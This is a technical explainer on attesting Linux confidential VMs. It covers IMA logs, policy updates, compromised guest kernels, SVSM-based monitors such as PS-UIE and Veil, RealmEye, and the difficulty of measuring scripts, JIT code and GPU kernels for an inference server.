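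Before one of the experiments, an automatic update inside the guest changed the boot menu, which altered three GRUB entries in the boot log. Intel's security firmware was up to date, but the verifier rejected the boot log and withheld the key. The researchers confirmed the change against a maintenance boot they had verified.

The verifier was right to refuse, even though nobody had attacked the machine. GRUB's configuration can determine which kernel starts and with what options, and the verifier could not distinguish a harmless edit from a dangerous one. With only the register values, the verifier would still have refused, but the researchers would not have known that three GRUB entries were responsible. This single incident does not show how often updates would lock out a service in ordinary use.

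The service also put a hash of the whole CCEL in the report data, which ties that copy of the log to the quote, including the descriptive text that replay ignores. The hash proves only which log the service supplied, so the verifier still has to replay the log for evidence that it is true.

Li and colleagues conclude that changes to the guest need coordinated policy updates. An operator can turn off automatic updates, compute the new hashes, add them to the policy, and then install the update. After every machine has restarted, the operator should remove the old hashes. Otherwise, the host could start a machine from an old disk that still has the flaws the update fixed. Skipping the policy change may not cause a problem right away because, as Intel points out, a new kernel isn't measured until the machine restarts. A server updated in March could be locked out of its key when it restarts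 in June.

### Long logs and kernel restarts

A verifier doesn't need to replay old entries at each poll. It can store the PCR value it reached and continue from there with the new entries. The IMA documentation recommends this approach, since a machine that has run for a long time has usually measured most of its files already. The verifier should still keep the old entries, because if a library it accepted later turns out to have a serious flaw, the stored PCR value alone would not show which machines had loaded it.

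The Linux kernel documentation's *IMA Measurements Export and Delete* explains how an agent can use the deletion feature in Linux 7.2 without breaking attestation. The agent moves the whole measurement list out of the kernel, saves it, and replays the entries until the result matches the quote. It sends the verifier the entries up to that point and keeps the rest for the next quote. Or it can work out how many entries the quote covers and delete only those from the kernel.

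The saved entries can be stored on an untrusted disk, because replay would expose any change. The host can still destroy them, and the machine then can't satisfy a verifier that needs them until the machine restarts. The documentation advises keeping every entry even after one verifier has accepted it, because a second verifier has no stored value and must replay the log from the beginning.

Replacing the kernel through kexec used to lose part of the log. Linux copied IMA's log when an administrator loaded the new kernel, possibly well before switching to it. If IMA measured any files in between, they were included in PCR 10 but missing from the copied log, so replay failed from then on. Chen (2025), in *[PATCH v12 6/9] ima*, moved the copying to the moment of the switch. The kernel's history for *ima_kexec.c* dates the change to 29 April 2025.

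Another of Chen's changes adds two markers to the log. A `kexec_load` entry between the last two `boot_aggregate` entries shows the verifier that the machine switched kernels without a full restart. If there is no `kexec_execute` entry after such a switch, some measurements are missing from the log, and the machine can't pass the check again until it fully restarts. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by disabling kexec in their guest.

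## What if the guest kernel is compromised?

IMA is part of the guest kernel, so a verifier who relies on its log also relies on that kernel. Measured boot shows that the approved kernel started, but not that its owner still controls it. The log is fairly reliable if an attacker has to load a file to take over the kernel, but much less reliable if the attacker exploits a flaw in software that is already running.

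### Recording a file before it runs

Suppose an intruder with root access to the inference server installs a rootkit, malicious software that takes over the kernel and hides itself. It comes as a kernel module, a file of extra code that Linux can load while running. If IMA's policy covers modules, events happen in this order:

1. The intruder asks the kernel to load the module.
2. The kernel, which is still honest, hashes the file, adds the hash to IMA's log and extends PCR 10.
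3. The module runs, and the intruder controls the kernel.

The rootkit can now delete its line from the log, but its hash stays in PCR 10 because a protected vTPM does not let the kernel overwrite that register. Another extend would not restore the old value, and software cannot reset PCRs 0 to 15, according to the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_pcrreset*. At the next quote, the verifier will find either an unapproved hash or a log that doesn't reproduce the value in PCR 10. Restarting the machine clears PCR 10, but it also clears the rootkit from memory, and loading it again would produce a new entry. The intruder can also stop the server from answering, so the verifier should treat a missing response as a failure.

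However, the rootkit could copy the model's weights in the seconds before the next quote.

*Veil* (Ahmad, Ou and colleagues, 2023) applies the same order to Linux's audit log, which records events such as the installation of a kernel module. Veil is a security monitor for SEV-SNP guests that runs at VMPL0, while the operating system runs at VMPL3. Before a critical event, the kernel passes the log entry to a service at VMPL1, and it lets the event go ahead only after the service has stored the entry in memory that the operating system cannot reach. Veil relies on the kernel to pass on correct entries only until an attacker compromises it.

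### When the attacker loads no file

*COKEMON* (Thorens and Shinde, 2026) describes a typical route into a Linux kernel. A remote attacker runs a program on the machine, perhaps in a container, or takes over an existing program, such as a web server or database. The attacker then uses that program to exploit a flaw in Linux and gain the kernel's privileges. Such flaws are common. Ahmad and colleagues put Linux at more than 31 million lines of code, with hundreds of new vulnerabilities discovered each year.

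An attacker can do all this without loading a new file. On the inference server, the attacker might send a malformed request that exploits a memory error in the approved server program and places code in its memory. That code could then attack the kernel. Every hash in IMA's log would still belong to approved software, because the machine has loaded no other files.

Once the guest kernel is compromised, the attacker controls what IMA records. The kernel can start programs without logging them or extending PCR 10, and it can also add false entries. Suppose a library has a serious flaw, and the verifier requires the patched version before it releases any more keys. The compromised kernel can log the patched library's hash and extend PCR 10 with it while still running the old version. The verifier's checks then pass, because the vTPM signs the quote, replaying the log gives the quoted PCR 10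 value, and every entry is on the allowlist.

The log entries from before the break-in remain genuine. Thorens and Shinde point out that if an audit log is stored out of the kernel's reach, an analyst can use it to trace an attack up to the moment of compromise. IMA's log is less useful for this because it can show that a vulnerable version of the server was running, but does not record the request that exploited it.

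A compromised kernel can also read the memory of the programs it runs, so the weights and the users' prompts are already exposed. Later quotes can affect only what the verifier does next, such as sending a new key, and those quotes can show no sign of the compromise.

Even with an honest kernel, research has shown that IMA can miss changed file contents when the storage is hostile.

One response is to keep the recorder in the guest kernel and harden it. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) records events with IMA and with eBPF programs, which are small programs that Linux checks and then runs inside the kernel. One eBPF guard allows only an approved policy program to load or change other eBPF programs. Another blocks other processes from accessing the stored logs and policies. The code comes from a read-only disk protected by dm-verity. These guards help against a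 rogue administrator or another tenant on the same machine, but they run in the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can switch them off. Galanou and colleagues chose this design partly because an SVSM requires changes to the guest's software and firmware, which makes it harder to use with standard cloud services.

### Loading kernel modules from above the kernel

A protected vTPM stops a compromised kernel from rewriting the register, but the kernel still controls what goes into it. Several research systems therefore also move measurement to a level above the operating system. On SEV-SNP, measurement can run in an SVSM because, as Asad and colleagues note, even a compromised kernel cannot read or change the SVSM's memory.

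In Veil, a protected service does most of the work of loading a kernel module. It verifies the module's signature, places the module in memory, connects it to the rest of the kernel using a protected table of addresses, and makes the finished code read-only. If the service only checked the signature and handed the file back, an attacker with root access could change the module between the check and the loading.

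The kernel can't get around the service by loading a module on its own. Each page has separate VMPL permissions for reading, writing, kernel-mode execution and user-mode execution. Veil makes the kernel's code pages unwritable and forbids kernel-mode execution of its data pages. If the kernel skips the request, the module's code is on a page that the processor won't execute in kernel mode. Ahmad and colleagues tested the write protection by making a module's code writable in the operating system's own page tables and trying to overwrite it. The processor blocked the write and the whole machine halted.

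With this protection, a small test module took 5.7% longer to load and 4.2% longer to unload. However, the prototype was incomplete. It reused some of the kernel's own module-loading code, and its monitor did not yet include the cryptography for measurement and communication with the user.

*VMPL-KMI* (Mei, Wang and Lin, 2025) also protects kernel modules in confidential VMs. According to *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026), it runs in an SVSM at VMPL0, measures modules as they load, and uses VMPL permissions to protect their code and read-only data.

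Both systems rely on AMD's hardware and on their own privileged code. Neither makes the kernel's writable data trustworthy. An attacker who exploits a flaw in approved kernel code can still change a pointer or a user's privileges without adding any code.

### How PS-UIE checks ordinary programs

Mao and Chang's system, published in June 2026, extends the idea from kernel modules to programs and shared libraries. Its monitor runs in COCONUT-SVSM at VMPL0, and hooks in the guest's Linux kernel at VMPL1 send it requests. The hooks cover three ways in which a file's contents can become executable memory:

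- `execve` starts a program. The monitor checks both the program and the dynamic loader, a helper that loads the program's libraries.
- `mmap` can map a file directly as executable code, as happens with shared libraries.
- `mprotect` can make an existing mapping executable.

PS-UIE refuses by default to make memory executable if no file lies behind it.

When the inference server loads a library, the check works like this:

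1. The server asks the kernel to map the library as code, and a hook holds up the request.
2. The kernel describes the request to the monitor, including the type of event, the file's role and identity, and the code to measure.
3. The monitor reads the code from the guest's memory and computes the hash itself.
4. It looks for a policy rule that matches the event, the role and the hash. If no rule matches, it applies a default action.
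5. It records the event in its own log and extends PCR 16 of the SVSM's vTPM with the record's hash.
6. It returns its decision, and the kernel either completes the mapping or reports an error to the server.

The monitor can also run in a mode that records everything without blocking anything. In either mode, it hashes only the executable parts of a file, whereas IMA hashes the whole file. Changing the constants or text in a program's data would therefore change IMA's hash but not the monitor's.

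A trusted third party, which could be the machine's owner, signs the policies. At first the monitor has no policy and only records. The third party examines these records, then signs a policy that names the value it saw in PCR 16. Before installing the policy, the monitor checks the signature and compares that value with the register's current one. If the machine has loaded something else in the meantime, the values differ and the monitor rejects the policy. Each policy also carries a number called an epoch, so that nobody can reinstall an old one.

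To check the machine later, a verifier sends a nonce and receives the monitor's log, details of the active policy, and a vTPM quote of PCR 16. The guest kernel only relays these messages. The verifier replays the log as it would replay IMA's.

### What the checks cost

Each request requires a switch to VMPL0 and back. PS-UIE can optionally avoid some of these switches by using a Bloom filter, a compact summary of the set of approved file hashes. A lookup can wrongly indicate that a hash is in the set, but never that it is absent, so the guest can refuse a file that the filter rules out without asking the monitor. The guest must still ask about every other file, and it cannot change the filter.

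Mao and Chang ran their tests on a server with an AMD EPYC 7763 processor. The table shows how many times longer each operation took than on the same system with PS-UIE switched off. The ranges for shared libraries cover files from 4 KB to 1 MB.

| Operation | Enforcing the policy | Enforcing with the fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Start a 4 KB program | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Start a 1 MB program | 9.19 | 8.49 |
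| Map one shared library | 1.71 to 3.29 | 1.22 to 1.98 |
| Map 16 shared libraries | 2.54 to 2.60 | 1.30 to 1.33 |

Even without enforcement, recording made a 4 KB program take 1.08 times as long to start as it does natively, and a 1 MB program 8.50 times as long. Most of the delay for a large program therefore comes from measuring its contents, not from looking up the policy.

The fast path makes the library figures look better than they would be in practice. Mao and Chang attribute the improvement to early rejection of unapproved files, but a healthy server loads mostly approved files and has to wait for the monitor on each one. The middle column is a better guide to that server's overhead.

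How much the delay matters depends on the workload. It would barely affect an inference server that loads its code once and runs for weeks, even if its libraries are much larger than 1 MB. A build server that starts thousands of short-lived programs would slow down more. Mao and Chang don't describe a cache like IMA's, which avoids measuring unchanged files again. They also mention tests of Redis, a database, but report results only for the three ways of making memory executable.

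### Can the kernel bypass PS-UIE?

Mao and Chang criticize IMA because a compromised guest operating system can make its results untrustworthy. Yet their security analysis assumes that the hooks in that operating system "faithfully issue requests" to the monitor. An attacker who controls the kernel can remove a hook and map a malicious library without sending a request, so the monitor's log and PCR 16 don't change. The attacker could also send a request for an approved library and then map different memory for the server to run.

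PS-UIE does not defend against an attacker who has already taken over the kernel. It does protect the policy and the decision procedure from tampering, and it keeps the log where a compromised kernel can't overwrite it. Before the kernel is compromised, PS-UIE can also block an unapproved program that might have been used to attack it.

SEV-SNP could make the hooks less important by letting the monitor block user-mode execution of every page it has not approved, much as Veil does for kernel mode. If the kernel skipped the request for approval, no program could execute the page. PS-UIE instead sends its decision to the kernel and relies on the kernel to apply it. Mao and Chang refer to a discussion of possible hardening, but their paper does not contain one.

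A separate problem with PCR 16 is that the operating system can reset it on some TPMs. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* lists this register as reserved for debugging, where developers need to be able to start again from a clean value. A TPM assigns each command a locality, a number that indicates what kind of software sent it. In Android's copy of the TPM reference code, commands from localities 0 to 3 can reset PCR 16, and the operating system normally uses locality 0. No locality can reset PCRs 0 to 15. According to the tpm2-tools manual, the manufacturer decides whether to allow the reset. In Chromium's *Enable PCR_Reset*, developers had to switch the reset command on when they built their TPM software.

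Mao and Chang don't say whether their vTPM prevents the guest from resetting or extending PCR 16. If the guest can reset it, an intruder with root access could defeat the log without compromising the kernel. Suppose the monitor is only recording, and its log contains an approved program followed by a malicious one. The intruder resets PCR 16 and extends it with the hash of the approved program's record. When the verifier requests evidence, the monitor sends the full log through the guest, where the intruder deletes the malicious program's record. The vTPM's quote is fresh and genuine, and it matches the shortened log. Numbering the records doesn't prevent this, because no secret goes into their hashes. The intruder can renumber the remaining records, recompute their hashes and rebuild PCR 16 from them.

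If the guest can extend PCR 16 but not reset it, the damage is smaller because an intruder could add false records but not remove real ones. The vTPM runs alongside the monitor in the SVSM, so it could refuse extend and reset commands from the guest. Moving the log to a PCR that nobody can reset would solve only part of the problem, since the guest might still extend it.

Placing more software at VMPL0 also adds risk. PS-UIE's monitor adds about 2,500 lines of code at the level where the vTPM keeps its keys, and that code must handle requests from a kernel that may be hostile. Thorens and Shinde warn that a flaw in a highly privileged monitor can endanger the whole system. COKEMON, their system for Arm machines, gives each monitor access only to the memory it needs and fixes those limits at boot. It slowed realistic workloads by 0% to 13%.

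### Attesting only an enclave inside the guest

Another approach is to attest only the program that handles the secrets, not the guest's operating system. *The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents NestedSGX, which creates enclaves inside an SEV-SNP guest. An enclave is a protected region of memory that holds part of an application. A security monitor at VMPL0 loads the enclave's code, measures it and reports the result. The guest's operating system can run any code at VMPL1, but it cannot read the enclave's memory.

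If a compromised kernel does not request a measurement and runs the model server outside an enclave, the monitor never attests that server, and a verifier that requires the enclave's measurement does not release the key to the weights. Wang and colleagues measured an average slowdown below 2% for programs that mainly use the processor and memory, and below 15.68% for those that mainly read and write files or network data. The slowdown is greater for the second group because an enclave has to switch to the operating system for these operations.

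The user still has to trust AMD's hardware, the monitor and the code inside the enclave. NestedSGX does not protect against memory errors in the enclave code or its mishandling of false results from the operating system. Developers also have to adapt the application to run in an enclave, which loses some of the convenience of a confidential VM.

### Scanning an Arm guest from outside

While the systems described so far check code as it loads, *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scans the kernel for signs that an intruder has already changed it. It was built for Arm's confidential VMs, called realms. A realm has no equivalent of VMPLs, so the scanner runs in the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the trusted layer that manages realms from outside.

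The scanner reads the realm's memory and saved processor registers directly while the realm is paused. It doesn't ask the guest's operating system for anything, so it needs no honest hooks. It performs two checks:

- It follows the kernel's internal list of running processes, which can reveal a process that the usual tools don't show.
- It finds the system call table, which tells the kernel where to find the code for each service it offers to programs. An address outside the kernel's main code suggests that an intruder has redirected a call.

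Qu and colleagues tested both checks with Diamorphine, a real rootkit. The rootkit hid a process from the `ps` command, but the scanner still found it in the kernel's list. The scanner also detected that Diamorphine had redirected two system calls. The scanner raised no alarm on a clean kernel.

The test was fairly easy, because Diamorphine hides a process by filtering what programs see and leaves the kernel's own process list intact. RealmEye bypasses that filtering but still relies on the kernel's data, so a rootkit that removed its process from the list, or changed a pointer somewhere other than the system call table, might escape both checks. The search for the table starts from a register, VBAR_EL1, that Qu and colleagues say software in the realm cannot forge. However, an Arm kernel sets this register itself when it boots, so an attacker who controls the kernel may be able to steer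 the search toward a decoy.

The host could also help the rootkit. If the owner requests a scan through the host, the host can warn the rootkit, which then restores the original table until the scan is over. To prevent this, RealmEye can start scans on its own. The intervals need to be irregular, since the host might notice the pauses and learn a fixed schedule. Qu and colleagues compare this with 00SEVen, an earlier system that scans SEV-SNP guests from VMPL0. Its requests pass through the host, so the host can always tell when a scan is coming.

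The prototype also needs a better way to report results. It encrypts a process count and a status code with a key built into the software. It includes nothing to show when the scan took place, so a host could save the encrypted result of a clean scan and deliver it again after a break-in. Qu and colleagues plan to replace the fixed key with one negotiated through attestation, which would at least stop a host from reusing results from earlier sessions.

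The owner of a realm has to trust the processor, the firmware that switches between Arm's protected environments, and the RMM, which now includes the scanner. The owner of any realm already has to trust all three, but RealmEye adds code to the RMM, which manages every realm on the machine. The owner also can't install RealmEye alone, because the RMM is part of the platform.

Qu and colleagues ran their tests on Arm's simulator because no commercial hardware with these features was available. Checking 50 processes took about 1.2 million simulated cycles, and finding and checking the system call table took about 192 million. The simulator doesn't model caches, so these figures are useful for comparing the two checks but don't predict the delay on a real server. On Intel machines, the TDX module has a position similar to the RMM's, but Qu and colleagues knew of no published system that scans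 trust domains in this way.

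## Why are scripts and JIT-compiled code hard to measure?

Even with an honest kernel, a program can run code that leaves no entry in IMA's log. IMA acts only when the kernel runs, maps or opens a file. Python and other interpreters read a script as text and carry out its instructions themselves, so the kernel handles the script like any other data file. Just-in-time (JIT) compilers write machine code into memory while a program runs, often without creating a file.

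### Four ways to run one script

Suppose an intruder on the inference server has a Python script, `job.py`, that copies the model's weights to another machine. An execute-only policy measures programs as they start and files mapped as executable code. A read-everything policy also measures every file that any user opens for reading. The table lists the files each policy adds to the log, omitting shared libraries.

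| How the code runs | Execute-only policy | Read-everything policy |
|---|---|---|
| `./job.py` | Python and the script | Python, the script, imported modules, data files |
| `python3 job.py` | Python | The same as above |
| `python3 < job.py` | Python | The same as above |
| `python3 fetch.py`, which downloads the code and passes it to `exec` | Python | Python, `fetch.py`, imported modules, data files, but not the downloaded code |

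With `./job.py`, the kernel starts the script by reading the interpreter's name from its first line and then starting that interpreter. A code comment by Zohar and Sassu (2024), in *[PATCH v23 8/8] ima* explains that IMA's hook runs for both the script and the interpreter. With `python3 job.py`, the kernel starts only Python, which opens the script as data. With `python3 < job.py`, the shell opens the script and passes it to Python as standard input.

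Neither policy records the downloaded code, because it goes from a network connection into Python's memory without passing through a file. The same is true of code that another program pipes into Python. A verifier who approves `fetch.py` in effect approves whatever the other server sends.

Even with `./job.py`, the execute-only policy misses the ordinary Python modules that the script imports.

Python's cache complicates the read-everything policy. Python saves the compiled form of each imported module in a `.pyc` file and normally reads that file the next time. By default, it uses the source file's size and modification time to check whether the saved copy is current, without opening the source. An intruder can therefore replace an approved module's `.pyc` file without changing the source. The replacement's hash goes into the log, but a verifier needs reference values for `.pyc` files to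 recognize it as wrong. These are awkward to collect because each file contains the source's timestamp and may differ between two machines with identical source code. Python can store a hash of the source instead of the timestamp, which removes that difference.

### The cost of measuring every read

Under a read-everything policy, IMA has to hash a whole file before a program can read any of it. If a program needs one record from a 100 GB database, it waits for IMA to hash all 100 GB, which takes 100 seconds at an assumed speed of 1 GB per second. If the database then changes, the next program to open it waits again, and the verifier has no reference value for either hash.

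The log entries are also ambiguous. A backup program that copies `job.py` produces the same entry as Python running it. If the backup program reads the file first, IMA doesn't log it again when Python reads it later. The verifier can then tell that something opened the script, but not whether anything ran it.

A rule limited to files with a particular owner avoids most of this overhead, but it misses `job.py` if the intruder saves it under another owner.

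### How an interpreter can ask the kernel

Only the interpreter knows which of the files it opens are code. Since version 6.14, Linux has had a flag named `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` with which an interpreter can pass that information to the kernel, as Soss (2026), in *[PATCH v2] add execveat syscall wrapper*, notes. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst* dates the merge to 23 January 2025. With an interpreter that supports the flag, `python3 job.py` would work like this:

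1. Python opens `job.py`.
2. Python calls `execveat`, a system call for starting programs, on the open file and adds the flag. The kernel makes the checks it would make before running the file, including its permissions and the rules of any security modules, but starts nothing.
3. IMA measures the script as if the kernel were about to run it, and appraises it if the policy requires that.
4. The kernel returns its answer, and Python either reads the script or refuses.

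An execute-only policy then records `job.py` without also recording every database and log file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* advises interpreters to make the call for every file they treat as code, so Python would have to check imported modules as well.

Two security bits determine what the interpreter should do with the result of the check. A service manager or container engine sets them for a process and can lock them. With `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE`, the interpreter should refuse any script that fails the check. With `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE`, it should refuse code that someone types or passes as an argument, as with `python3 -c`. It may still accept a script through standard input if the input is a file that passes the check. When both bits are off, which is the default, the interpreter should still make the call but ignore the result. The call alone lets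 IMA record the script and lets administrators find out what a stricter setting would block.

The kernel cannot force an interpreter to request a check or act on the result. Zohar and Sassu leave enforcement to the interpreter and give these checks their own message type in the audit log, so that an administrator can distinguish them from checks the kernel enforces. A verifier who relies on this mechanism therefore has to approve a specific build of Python that requests the check and acts on the result. One older interpreter on the same disk, such as an unmodified Perl, is enough to bypass the mechanism. An approved script that downloads text and evaluates it can also bypass it, because the check applies only to regular files.

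Andy Lutomirski, a kernel developer, pointed out that the call also fails to specify to the kernel which language the interpreter runs. An intruder might pass an approved Python script to Bash, which could interpret the same text differently.

### Changing a script after the check

Linux blocks writes to a program file while the program runs, but not to a script that an interpreter has open. Another process could therefore change the script after the kernel checks it but before the interpreter reads it. Salaün (2025), in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed letting interpreters block writes to a script while they use it. Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's file system layer, rejected the proposal. He argued that interpreters should solve the problem themselves, and that a feature that makes arbitrary files unwritable would enable denial-of-service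 attacks and break existing programs.

IMA already logs a violation when one program opens a file for writing while another reads it, so Roberto Sassu, an IMA developer, thought measurement could do without the new feature. But IMA skips that test for files the kernel is about to run, on the assumption that nobody can write to them, and the interpreter's check uses the same code. A process that opened the script for writing beforehand can therefore wait for IMA to hash the approved text and then change it. The log then contains the approved hash, and attestation succeeds. Sassu's remedy was to add the violation test to this hook. The problem doesn't arise on a disk protected by dm-verity, because nobody can write to the scripts.

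### Which interpreters make the call in 2026

The mechanism took years to reach the kernel. Slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference list four earlier proposals, starting with `O_MAYEXEC`, a flag for opening files. Meanwhile, some hardened systems maintained their own modified interpreters, according to a cover letter archived by Openwall (2024). The new flag was meant to make those modified versions unnecessary and to close what the letter calls a major gap in IMA.

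Interpreters have been slow to adopt the call. The kernel comes with a demonstration interpreter by Salaün, in *[PATCH v23 7/8] samples/check-exec*, whose language can only set a counter and add to it. A request on GitHub to add support to Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, links to a proof of concept for Python. In a talk, Salaün (2025) still described adapting the interpreters as a next step. In June 2026, Soss was proposing that musl, a C library, add a convenience function for `execveat` that interpreters could use to make the call. An operator should assume that an ordinary release of Python, Bash or Node.js does not make the call unless its source code or release notes show otherwise.

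One obstacle is compatibility. Berger (2024), in *[PATCH v2] ima*, observed that `python foo.py` works today even if `foo.py` lacks execute permission, which the kernel's check requires. Imported modules usually lack it too, so much existing software would fail to start if Python enforced this check. For services whose scripts IMA or dm-verity already protects, the kernel documentation suggests denying interactive code first and restricting files later, once they have the right permissions.

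Security modules have added support for the new flag faster than interpreters have. Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) is a Linux module that allows code to run only from approved sources, such as a disk protected by dm-verity. In November 2025 its maintainer accepted a change by Huang (2025), in *[PATCH v3 0/2] ipe* that uses the flag to apply IPE's rules to scripts. The Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* warns that this has no effect on existing interpreters until someone adds the call to them.

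### Machine code that has no file

The Java virtual machine starts by interpreting a program's bytecode, a compact intermediate form. When a method turns out to run often, a JIT compiler translates it into machine code:

1. When it starts, the virtual machine obtains a region of memory that is both writable and executable.
2. The compiler writes machine code into the region.
3. The processor jumps to that code.

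The kernel is involved only in the first step, when the region is still empty. The memory is anonymous, meaning that no file backs it, so IMA has nothing to hash. The compiler can then add and replace code in the region for weeks without making another request to the kernel.

Other runtimes keep each page either writable or executable and ask the kernel to switch it between the two. The kernel could hash the page at the switch, but the verifier would have no reference value to compare with the hash. Generated code often contains memory addresses, which Linux randomizes each time a program starts. The code also depends on what the program has done so far. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Node.js, optimizes a function for the types of values it has received, and discards the optimized code if a different type arrives. The same script can therefore produce different machine code on two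 servers that received the same requests in a different order.

The inference server may use several such compilers.

| What generates the code | What it starts from | Where the result goes | What an execute-only IMA policy records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java virtual machine | Bytecode | Anonymous memory | The virtual machine |
| V8 | JavaScript text | Anonymous memory | The engine |
| PyTorch, for the processor | C++ that PyTorch writes itself | A shared library in a cache folder | The C++ compiler and the new library |
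| Triton | Python functions | The GPU, and a cache folder | Python and the compiler |
| GPU driver | Portable GPU code called PTX | The GPU, and a cache folder | The driver's libraries |
| Linux's eBPF compiler | Bytecode from a program | Kernel memory | The program that supplied the bytecode |

When PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, compiles code for the processor, it generates C++, runs an ordinary compiler on it and loads the resulting library, so IMA records a hash. But the hash varies with the compiler's version and the processor's features, and it is unlikely to be on anyone's allowlist. A strict verifier would therefore reject a healthy server. If the verifier ignores the cache folder, which is under `/tmp` by default, an intruder can load a malicious library from there.

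### GPU kernels and their caches

PyTorch usually generates GPU code in Triton, a language for writing compute kernels as Python functions. Triton compiles each function for the installed GPU. It can also time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so small timing differences may cause two identical servers to run different code.

Many programs also contain PTX, which the GPU's driver translates into machine code when the program loads it. Updating the driver can therefore change the machine code even if the application stays the same.

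The CPU never executes GPU kernels. Linux treats a compiled GPU kernel as data that the driver copies to a device, so none of IMA's hooks for executable files run. Restrictions on executable memory in the guest don't affect it either. A confidential GPU can attest its own firmware, but its attestation report doesn't list the GPU kernels that applications send it later.

Triton and the driver save their compiled code to make the next start faster. Triton finds a saved kernel by a key computed from the source code, the compiler and the options. The key doesn't depend on the saved bytes, so it doesn't reveal a change to them. If the cache is on an ordinary disk, the host can replace a kernel between two starts, and Triton will load the replacement. The altered kernel could leak prompts or change the model's answers, even though the source code and compiler still have their approved hashes. The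 server should keep these caches in the VM's encrypted memory and start with them empty, or load them from a read-only image.

### eBPF programs

A program can add eBPF code to the kernel, for example to monitor network traffic, by passing bytecode through a system call. The kernel checks that the bytecode is safe to run, for instance that it only accesses memory it is allowed to use. On most servers, the kernel then compiles the bytecode to machine code. A verifier can't learn from the safety check who wrote the eBPF code or whether it copies data it shouldn't.

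IMA measures kernel modules because they come from files, but it doesn't measure eBPF bytecode, which arrives in a memory buffer. Hashing the buffer would help only partly, because loaders often adjust the bytecode to the running kernel, so the same source can give different bytes on two kernel versions. Linux can also use random values to disguise constants in the compiled code, which makes attacks harder but changes the machine code on every load.

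A simpler approach is to restrict who may load eBPF programs, as the guard by Galanou and colleagues does. The verifier can then check the one approved loader by its hash.

### What hashes of the compiler and its inputs establish

A verifier who can't recognize generated code can still check where it came from. For a Java service, the log or a protected disk image can identify the Java virtual machine and every bytecode file. The verifier then infers that the machine code does what the bytecode specifies, even if the compiler's output varies between runs.

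The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The compiler translates correctly. A bug may turn harmless source code into machine code that corrupts memory, and attackers who can supply their own scripts, as on web pages, look for such bugs.
- The list of inputs is complete. It has to include options, environment variables and plug-ins, and any saved output that the compiler reuses.
- Nobody changes the code after the compiler has written it. Memory encryption keeps the host out, but not an intruder in the same process.
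- The program doesn't accept further code over the network.

Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, broke the last of these assumptions on a large scale in 2021. An attacker sent a web request with specially written text in a header. When the server logged the header, Log4j treated the text as an address, contacted the attacker's server and fetched a Java class, which the Java virtual machine then ran. Every file on the victim's server could match its approved hash throughout the attack.

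### Removing the need for unmeasured code

The most direct way to handle generated code is to forbid new executable memory. IPE does this under a strict default rule. A sample log in the kernel documentation shows IPE denying a program one 4,096-byte page, with question marks in place of the file path. Mao and Chang's PS-UIE also blocks new executable memory by default, and systemd has a setting that blocks it for a single service.

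This rule suits a server written in C or Rust. The standard Java virtual machine can't run under it even with its JIT compilers turned off, because it generates parts of its interpreter at startup. V8 can run without a JIT compiler, but more slowly. According to the IPE documentation, libffi, a library that connects programming languages, also generates short pieces of machine code in versions before 3.4.2. The rule doesn't restrict Python scripts, which need no executable memory of their own, or GPU kernels.

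Compiling in advance replaces code generated at run time with ordinary files that have fixed hashes. GraalVM can build a Java program into a single native executable, PyTorch can export a compiled model, and developers can include precompiled GPU code for particular chips. If they leave out the PTX, the driver cannot compile a new version for an unsupported GPU, so the program fails there. The builder then has to prepare and approve a separate version for each type of GPU. Java programs lose optimizations based on their runtime behavior, and those that create new classes as they run may need changes or may not work at all.

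For scripts, the most practical remedy is to put the interpreter, all packages and all `.pyc` files on a read-only image protected by dm-verity. The root hash then covers every byte, whether Python opens a module as code or as data. IPE can restrict compiled programs to the same image, but Python can still read a script from a writable folder such as `/tmp`. Mounting that folder with `noexec` blocks `./job.py` but not `python3 job.py`, unless Python makes the new check.

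Leaving shells, compilers and package installers out of the image removes the easiest ways to fetch and run more code. It also makes faults harder for administrators to investigate and prevents the server from installing missing packages. An inference server that needs Python still includes a complete interpreter, so an intruder who gains control of the Python process can run any Python code. Triton also needs its compiler at runtime unless all the kernels were compiled beforehand.

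### Measuring inside the language runtime

A language runtime can measure code that the kernel can't, because all code passes through the runtime before it runs. *Userspace Software Integrity Measurement* (Eckel and Riemann, 2021), which Mao and Chang count among the extensions of IMA, describes a library that lets an interpreter log the code it loads and extend a TPM register. Eckel and Riemann built the library into a Java virtual machine. A verifier can replay the resulting log the same way it replays IMA's.

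*SBOM.EXE* (Sharma, Wittlinger and colleagues, 2024) blocks unknown Java classes instead of reporting them. To build an allowlist before deployment, the tool takes every class in the Java standard library, downloads the program's declared dependencies and hashes their classes, and runs the program's tests to collect classes that appear only at runtime. In production, an agent inside the virtual machine hashes each class as it loads and stops the whole program if the class is unknown or altered.

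GraphHopper, a route-planning server, needed 49,260 entries. The standard library accounted for 25,309 and the program with its 165 dependencies for 23,685. The other 266 were classes that appeared at runtime. These were the hardest to list because Java gives some generated classes a number that depends on loading order. The same class may be called `$Proxy21` in one run and `$Proxy14` in the next, with its methods in a different order. The tool replaces the changing names with a fixed name and sorts the bytes before computing the hash.

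Sorting makes the hash stable but also weakens it. Two classes made of the same bytes in a different order get the same value, so the hash doesn't identify a class as strictly as an ordinary SHA-256 hash would. The method also doesn't remove every difference. One of GraphHopper's dependencies puts random identifiers into the classes it generates, so the allowlist was different each time.

The tool stopped three reproduced attacks, including Log4Shell, before the malicious class ran. Three real programs ran normally with it, and it slowed programs by at most 1%. These samples are small, and the allowlist is complete only if the tests trigger every feature that generates a class. If they miss a rarely used feature, the service shuts down the first time a customer uses it.

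SBOM.EXE doesn't extend any measurement register, so a remote verifier needs other evidence that its agent was active. A protected disk image could hold the agent, its allowlist and the command that starts Java with both. The agent checks bytecode but not the machine code that the JIT compiler generates from it. It also shares a process with the program it protects, so an attacker who corrupts that process's memory could disable it.

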